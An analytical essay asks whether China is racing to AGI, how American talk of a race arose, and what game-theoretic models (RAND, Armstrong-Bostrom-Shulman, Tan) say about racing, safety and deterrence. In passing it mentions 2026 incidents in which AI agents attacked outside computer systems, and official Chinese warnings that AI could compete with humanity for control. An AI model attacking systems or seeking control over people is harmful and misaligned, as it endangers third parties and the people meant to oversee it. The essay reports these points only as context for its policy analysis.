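The plan does not mention AGI, but it calls for better AI chips and very large computing clusters, which AGI would also require. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the national five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is also less dramatic than the English one and closer to "general-purpose AI".

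Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he told a House committee that China's AI industry is running several other races. Chinese developers compete to get more out of each chip, for example by building models that use only some of their parameters for each token. They also compete for users, and people have downloaded Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones. They compete to put AI into machines too, and one company, Unitree, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

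Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes these priorities to limits on the industry as well as to government policy. If China can't get enough chips to win a race to AGI, it has good reason to pursue other goals in AI.

The difference in spending is hard to interpret for the same reason. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. In April, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, or about nine times as much per company. A government that expected AGI to bring dominance would try to close some of that gap. But MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, finds that AI models get less direct state support than the technology underneath them, such as chips. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* suggests this is because China expects models tailored to particular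 industries to pay off sooner than frontier models.

The open release of models is better evidence that China is not racing for dominance, because a government that expected AGI to decide the world's future would be unlikely to let its companies publish their progress. In July, President Xi Jinping urged other countries to use open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But the companies also have commercial reasons to release their models. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Alibaba did so to sell cloud services and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers. A company that is behind gives away little by releasing its models, and it might stop if it took the lead.

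### Companies that want AGI

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that experts have become less sure that China is uninterested in AGI. A leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot AI also names AGI as its goal, and that other companies talk about recursive self-improvement on earnings calls. He calls himself an outlier for thinking Chinese companies are more serious about this than most people believe.

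Zhipu, another leading developer, is raising $5 billion for its next models, a fully autonomous training system and more computing power, according to OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026). Its co-founder Tang Jie thinks that safety discussions may concern only low-level problems until models reach true AGI. jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

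Chinese founders have the same reason as American ones to describe a grand goal to investors, but far fewer resources to pursue it. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Chinese founders may also have a different goal. The researcher Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to need experience of the physical world, and to arrive slowly through robotics rather than in a sudden explosion of software. The writer jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they are probably not seeking a decisive strategic advantage, although they might still build something that gave China one.

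In the United States, too, companies are the main ones pursuing AGI. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If China is not in the race because its government has other priorities, it is hard to say that the United States is in the race either.

### Chips, warnings and talks

The Chinese state has a crash programme for chips. Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like" and says its purpose is to make nearly every part of the supply chain at home. Nvidia had 90 percent or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied almost 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. Both AGI and the AI Plus plan would require chips like these, so the programme is consistent with either aim.

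Officials' statements are also consistent with more than one goal. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, said on the Brookings podcast that the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America. These remarks suggest that China wants to compete in AI, but they don't show that it wants to reach AGI first.

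Chinese authorities have also described the dangers in strong terms. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

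*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue in September and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". The different names don't indicate different goals, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement. Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human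 control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such talks are compatible with a race, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while they kept building them.

### How Washington came to believe in a race

An article in Transformer traces American fears of an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Also in 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

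Other companies used the idea to seek contracts or avoid regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California AI safety bill, which it said would "let China take the lead on AI".

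Some officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. The research organisations CSET and RAND helped shape their thinking. Both had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and closely linked to Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

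The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but drew different conclusions from it. Anthropic and Nvidia each recommend a way for America to win that suits their own business. Anthropic says America should deny China advanced chips, while Nvidia says it should share American technology with the world.

Interested parties can still be right. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders warned that China's progress in AI should concern all Americans. Chinese companies have since built models only months behind the best American ones, which supports the warning. Altman's claim has held up much worse, because no Chinese AGI project of that kind has come to light in the nine years since he made it. One can therefore believe that China is a strong competitor without believing that it is racing to AGI.

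### How talk of a race can start one

A false belief that a race is under way can start one. Under the revised payoffs from the end of the last section, the benefit to China of racing depends on p, the probability it assigns to the United States racing. If China races, it gets 3 when the United States holds back and 1 when the United States races, for an average of 3 − 2p. If China holds back, it gets 3 and 0 in the same two cases, for an average of 3 − 3p. The average benefit of racing is the difference, p. If a crash programme reduces China's payoff by 0.3, China should hold back when p is below 0.3 and race when p is above it. An American announcement that raised p from 0.2 to 0.5 could therefore lead China to start a programme, which would seem to confirm American fears.

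There is a little direct evidence of this effect. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

Cutting off a country's chip supply gives it a stronger reason to race, because it harms the country as well as signalling hostility. Chan says that two rounds of American restrictions put China's chip programme into "high gear". The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from having its chips made in Taiwan and blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The Biden administration restricted exports of AI chips in 2022 and 2023. Chan thinks these controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese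 chipmaking in the longer term.

China had a plan in 2014 to lead in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, so the controls did not create its ambition. Chinese companies also gained some of their market share only because Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips there. But the Biden administration imposed its controls partly to stop China from reaching AGI first, and China is now building an industry that would make a later attempt at AGI much easier.

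American pressure explains the chip programme better than it explains Chinese companies' interest in AGI. Chorzempa says these companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on safety and security. If he is right, milder language from Washington would not change their plans much, but slower progress by American companies would give them less to follow.

### What would count as evidence of a race

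Some of the usual evidence for a Chinese race to AGI is weak. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. A government that only wanted prosperous industries would also build power stations and publish ambitious plans.

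Better evidence would be behaviour that makes little sense unless a government wants AGI first.

| Sign | A state racing to AGI would | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Move its best chips into one or a few large projects | Chips spread among competing companies, with no concerted effort to centralise them |
| Secrecy | Stop companies publishing their best models and methods | Many leading models still open, with Xi's encouragement |
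| Central programme | Give an AGI project a budget and a leader | A national effort for chips, but no known equivalent for AGI |
| Spending | Pay for frontier models beyond what customers would support | Much lower spending than in America, with little direct state support for models |
| Use of AI | Put automated research ahead of products | Government priority on adoption, though some companies are working on self-improvement |

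On this evidence, the Chinese government was not racing to AGI in 2026. It could be hiding a small project, but one large enough to match the leading American companies would be harder to hide. It would need huge numbers of chips, which Chinese AI companies are already short of.

Chinese companies could still race without a government programme, as American ones do. If DeepSeek alone stopped releasing its models, it might only want to charge for them. ByteDance, for example, does not release the model behind its popular chatbot, Doubao. It would be much more worrying if several leading companies stopped publishing at about the same time and the government began moving their chips into a single project.

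## How racing changes the risk, in formal models

Game theorists have turned the argument about racing into small models with explicit assumptions. Their conclusions range from cautious hope to near despair, depending mostly on how much danger a state adds by racing and how sure it is that its rival will race anyway.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a game of trust

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma behind the racing view. The table shows one state's payoffs in that game and in two altered versions.

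| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | With a shared catastrophe costing 2 | With cooperation worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing pays more whatever the rival does, so both states race and end up with 2 instead of 3.

Now suppose that if either or both states race, each has an expected loss of 2, because an unsafe AGI would also harm the loser of the race. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −2 by holding back and 0 by racing. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

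Suppose a state assigns probability q to its rival racing. Its average payoff is 2 − 2q if it races and 3 − 5q if it holds back, so it should race only if q is above one third. If the shared loss were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 80 percent. A bigger shared danger makes restraint easier to sustain, but two states that each expect the other to race will still both race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive a similar game in a different way. Besides lowering the payoffs for racing, as described earlier, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they think cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps the risk of war. The last column of the table shows the resulting game, in which a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to race. Only the order of their numbers matters, so the two-thirds threshold is illustrative.

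### Danger against the value of being first

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B from using the technology later. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

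Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever its rival does. It is therefore worth

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

A country that accelerates also brings the loss c on itself, unless its rival is already accelerating. If G is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If G is less than c, both countries can hold back, and neither gains by accelerating alone.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that G is 2.

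| Outcome for a country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 3, a country should accelerate only if it thinks its rival is more than one third likely to. The general rule is to accelerate only if

q > 1 − G/c.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes possible once both governments believe the danger outweighs the value of being first. They make the strong assumption that both governments see the danger in the same way. If they don't, one government that underestimates the danger is enough to start a race. Suppose Washington thinks c is 1 and Beijing thinks it is 3. Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it expects a payoff of 3 from accelerating and 1 from holding back, so it accelerates too.

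### When the countries choose more than once

Because governments and companies revise their plans as AI improves, Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with probability h, which ends the game. Otherwise, the countries collect the ordinary returns from their progress so far and choose again.

If the countries can't react to each other, restraint lasts only when

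(G − c) × h/(1 − h) < C − F,

where C is what a country earns per round when both keep to the baseline, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With G at 2, c at 1 and a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, the careful path has to earn only 0.11 more per round than the fast one. At a 50 percent chance it has to earn 1 more. But a company that improves its models faster probably earns more from them too, in which case F is larger than C and the condition fails whenever G is greater than c.

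The prospects improve if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose both keep to the baseline, and each will accelerate for good if the other ever does. A cheat then has the faster pace to itself for only one round. If ordinary returns are the same at every pace, neither country gains by cheating as long as

c > h × G.

With the same numbers, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but over repeated rounds the countries can sustain restraint as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below 50 percent.

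We can think of a round as the time it takes to notice cheating and respond, and h as the chance that AGI arrives in that time. Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in any given year. If inspectors catch a cheat within a month, h is about 3 percent and the agreement is safe. If they take three years, h is 66 percent and a country does better by cheating. The closer AGI is, the faster the inspectors have to be. Abraham and colleagues also stress verification, because a country can't punish cheating that it doesn't detect.

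Repetition has a worse effect in another RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). In its single-round game, the United States and China would enjoy the fastest economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. This result challenges the hope of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that the threat of sabotage alone will keep the peace. Root then adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable.

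Repetition may help in one RAND model and hurt in the other because future punishment deters only a country that expects to survive. A government that fears a first strike has little reason to protect its reputation for keeping promises. A build-up of dangers to both countries, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of AGI to others, could change the outcome in Root's model. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation, so shared danger can favour restraint in both RAND models.

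### How a close rival cuts safety

Abraham and colleagues give danger, c, the same value whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that a different assumption could change the game. Suppose that, in the earlier example, c is 3 when one country accelerates and 6 when both do. A country whose rival is racing then gets 1 by holding back and 0 by accelerating, so it should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race. Whether a country should race can therefore depend on how much danger a second racer adds, and to find that out we need a model in which competition itself affects safety.

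Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed the best-known formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In a simple version of their model, each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

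Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept defeat and expect s(1 − e). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also roughly what it can then expect to get. Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain safety of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. If its lead is 0.2 and e is 1, its maximum safety is 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, the maximum rises to 0.5. The leader would need a lead of 0.5 to reach that level without a reduction in enmity.

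This supports the claim that a country with a large lead can be more careful. But the leader in this model spends its whole lead on safety, because it gains nothing by winning by a bigger margin. A real government might prefer to keep its lead. The formula also suggests that talk of mortal rivalry itself increases the danger, because it raises e. When Bessent says "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead, he is describing a value of e close to 1.

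More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer. Suppose e is 1 and every team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. The average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1), which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Even if the leader always chooses as much safety as it can without losing its lead, disaster follows 67 percent of the time with two teams and 83 percent of the time with five.

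More surprisingly, information also increases the danger. Suppose two teams choose the same safety level s without knowing either team's capability. Each wins half the time, so a team that raises its safety by a small amount gains half that amount from safer victories. But its chance of winning falls by the full amount, which reduces its expected payoff by s times that amount. The gain and the loss balance when s is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

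| Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Teams must cut corners to stay ahead when they know they are nearly level. If they don't know who is ahead, they have no specific lead to protect. With five teams, this knowledge makes almost no difference, because they cut back heavily on safety either way.

### When the size of a catastrophe stops mattering

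The most pessimistic result comes from the finance scholar David Tan. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two countries that are already close to launching AGI. The first to launch wins a prize V. Its AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise a disaster costs each country D, including the one that didn't launch. If we leave out development costs and assume the loser gets none of the prize, the expected payoffs are

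launching first: πV − (1 − π)D

being beaten: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term appears in both lines, so launching first is better by πV, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, the chance of disaster is 0.3, and each country loses 50 in a disaster. A country that launches alone expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, and its rival expects −15. Both would get 0 if neither launched. But a country that is sure its rival will launch prefers −8 to −15, so it tries to launch first. If each country would lose 500 instead, the payoffs are −143 and −150, and launching first is still better by 7.

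Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a country launches even though it expects a loss. Suppose development costs 1 and a disaster costs 50. A country will then launch to avoid being beaten if the prize is more than about 1.4, although it expects a profit only if the prize is more than about 23. A planner who counted the harm to both countries would launch only for a prize above 44. Doubling the cost of a disaster to 100 widens the suicide region, because the top rises from about 23 to 44 while the bottom stays at about 1.4.

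Tan argues that nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more a country gains by waiting. An article on the Lowy Institute website concludes that the logic of mutual assured destruction does not apply to AGI.

The two countries in the example need only a little more time. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time t, and

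π = 1 − exp(−λt),

where λ sets how quickly researchers learn. If λ is 0.4 a year, π reaches 0.7 after three years. Ignoring development costs again, launching becomes worthwhile for one country after four and a half years and for the two together after six. Another 18 months would turn the launching country's expected loss into a gain, but neither country dares to give the other that time.

This result depends on each country being certain that its rival will launch. If the rival instead launches with probability q, a country loses 15q on average by waiting and 8 by launching, so waiting is better whenever q is below 53 percent. If the loss from the disaster is 500, waiting is better whenever q is below 95 percent. A worse disaster therefore does deter a country that is unsure whether its rival will launch. The rule derived earlier from Abraham and colleagues' model also gives 53 percent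 when G is 7 and c is 15.

Tan says that Abraham and colleagues model countries deciding whether to start a race, while he models a race already under way. Assuming a race is under way is reasonable for two countries within days of launching, but much less so for countries that are years away and can still influence each other, especially when the Chinese government does not appear to be racing to AGI.

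Tan also describes a case in which a worse catastrophe makes countries hurry more. Suppose each country thinks its own AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. If a disaster means a loss of 50, being beaten now gives −20, and launching first is better by 12 instead of 7. If it means a loss of 500, launching first is better by 57. The people most afraid of catastrophe then have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust their rivals less than themselves. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified building AI by saying that others would be less responsible, though at most one of them can be the safest.

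### Liability, prize-sharing and inspection

Tan concludes that promises to pause will fail unless something changes the payoffs. One of his proposals is that a side deposit money before launching and lose it if it launches without an independent safety certificate. Only the side that launches pays, so this cost doesn't cancel. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice D, because a disaster harms two countries. He admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks a smaller deposit would still discourage unsafe launches.

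His formula gives a larger deposit than his proposal requires. In the formula, a country loses the deposit only if a disaster follows, but under the proposal it loses the deposit whenever it launches without a certificate. A certain loss deters more than a 30 percent chance of the same loss, so in the example a deposit of 30 would deter as much as the formula's 100. A deposit of 30 is still three times the prize, and no authority exists that could make the American or Chinese government pay it.

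Another proposal is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a commitment to pass on part of any enormous profits from AI. If the loser gets a share S, the advantage of launching first falls to (1 − 2S)πV, minus the cost of development. With a development cost of 1, the loser's share must reach 48 percent before a country waits as long as the planner would. A 25 percent share barely helps, since it raises the smallest prize that triggers a launch only from 1.4 to 2.9.

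Modest sharing does more good when a country is unsure about its rival. If we leave out the development cost, a 25 percent share means a country should wait as long as its rival is less than 74 percent likely to launch, up from 53 percent. But a winner powerful enough to dominate everyone could stop sharing. The United States could likewise break the promises Aschenbrenner wants it to make to China after pulling ahead.

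Inspection can help or hurt, depending on the stage of the race. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years away from AGI, the leader can take its time. Near the end, inspections might show a country that it is about to lose, which could push it to launch an unfinished system. Tan therefore wants to combine inspection with prize-sharing. The other models also give mixed results. Inspection helps countries keep an agreement in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, but information about capabilities reduces safety in the version of Armstrong's model above. An inspection agreement might avoid this problem by revealing whether anyone has started a forbidden training run, but not how close each country is to AGI.

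Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of D. But a disaster could also make each country think its rival has become more cautious, which lowers q. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems, are a small test of his prediction. They were partly why Amodei called for a slower pace, but they did not persuade President Trump.

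### Where the shared assumptions fail

The models by Abraham and colleagues, Root, and Tan each have two players, and each player acts as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues note that the real contest includes several overlapping races among states, companies and researchers. With more players, restraint is harder to sustain. In Tan's example, a country should wait if the chance that anyone else launches is below 53 percent. If each rival is 10 percent likely to launch, that chance is 41 percent with five rivals and 65 percent with ten, so the country should wait in the first case but not the second. However, a government can take several players out of the race at once by regulating its own companies, which players in these models cannot do.

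The models also treat AGI as a single event that ends the contest. If its benefits arrive gradually and rivals can copy the technology, the second country gets much more than nothing. Abraham and colleagues point out that coming second could even be better than coming first, since a follower can learn from the leader's work. In that case, neither country would want to go first.

With no clear finish line, a country also has choices other than racing or holding back. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this would raise B, the payoff for coming second. If B rises from 2 to 6 in the earlier example, G falls from 2 to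 1, and a shared danger of 1.5 becomes enough to stop the country from accelerating first. A country can take these steps without anyone's agreement, but they do not reduce its rival's incentive to race. Similarly, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

The models' least realistic assumption may be that everyone knows the risks. In Tan's example, launching is worthwhile even without a rival if the chance of disaster is below 17 percent. A government that wrongly estimated the chance at 10 percent would expect to gain 4 by launching, so it would launch even without a race. Published estimates of the danger vary widely, and the most optimistic developer has the least reason to wait. Disagreement about the risk could therefore cause a premature launch even if the countries fully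 trusted each other.

Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, objects to treating catastrophe as one more drawback to weigh against national advantage. On this view, a government should first rule out strategies that carry too great a risk of irreversible catastrophe, and only then consider which of the rest serves it best. If a 30 percent chance of disaster is too high, neither country in Tan's example may launch, however sure it is that the other will. If only one country follows this rule, it gets −15 instead of −8 and prevents nothing, because its rival launches anyway. If both follow it, each gets 0.
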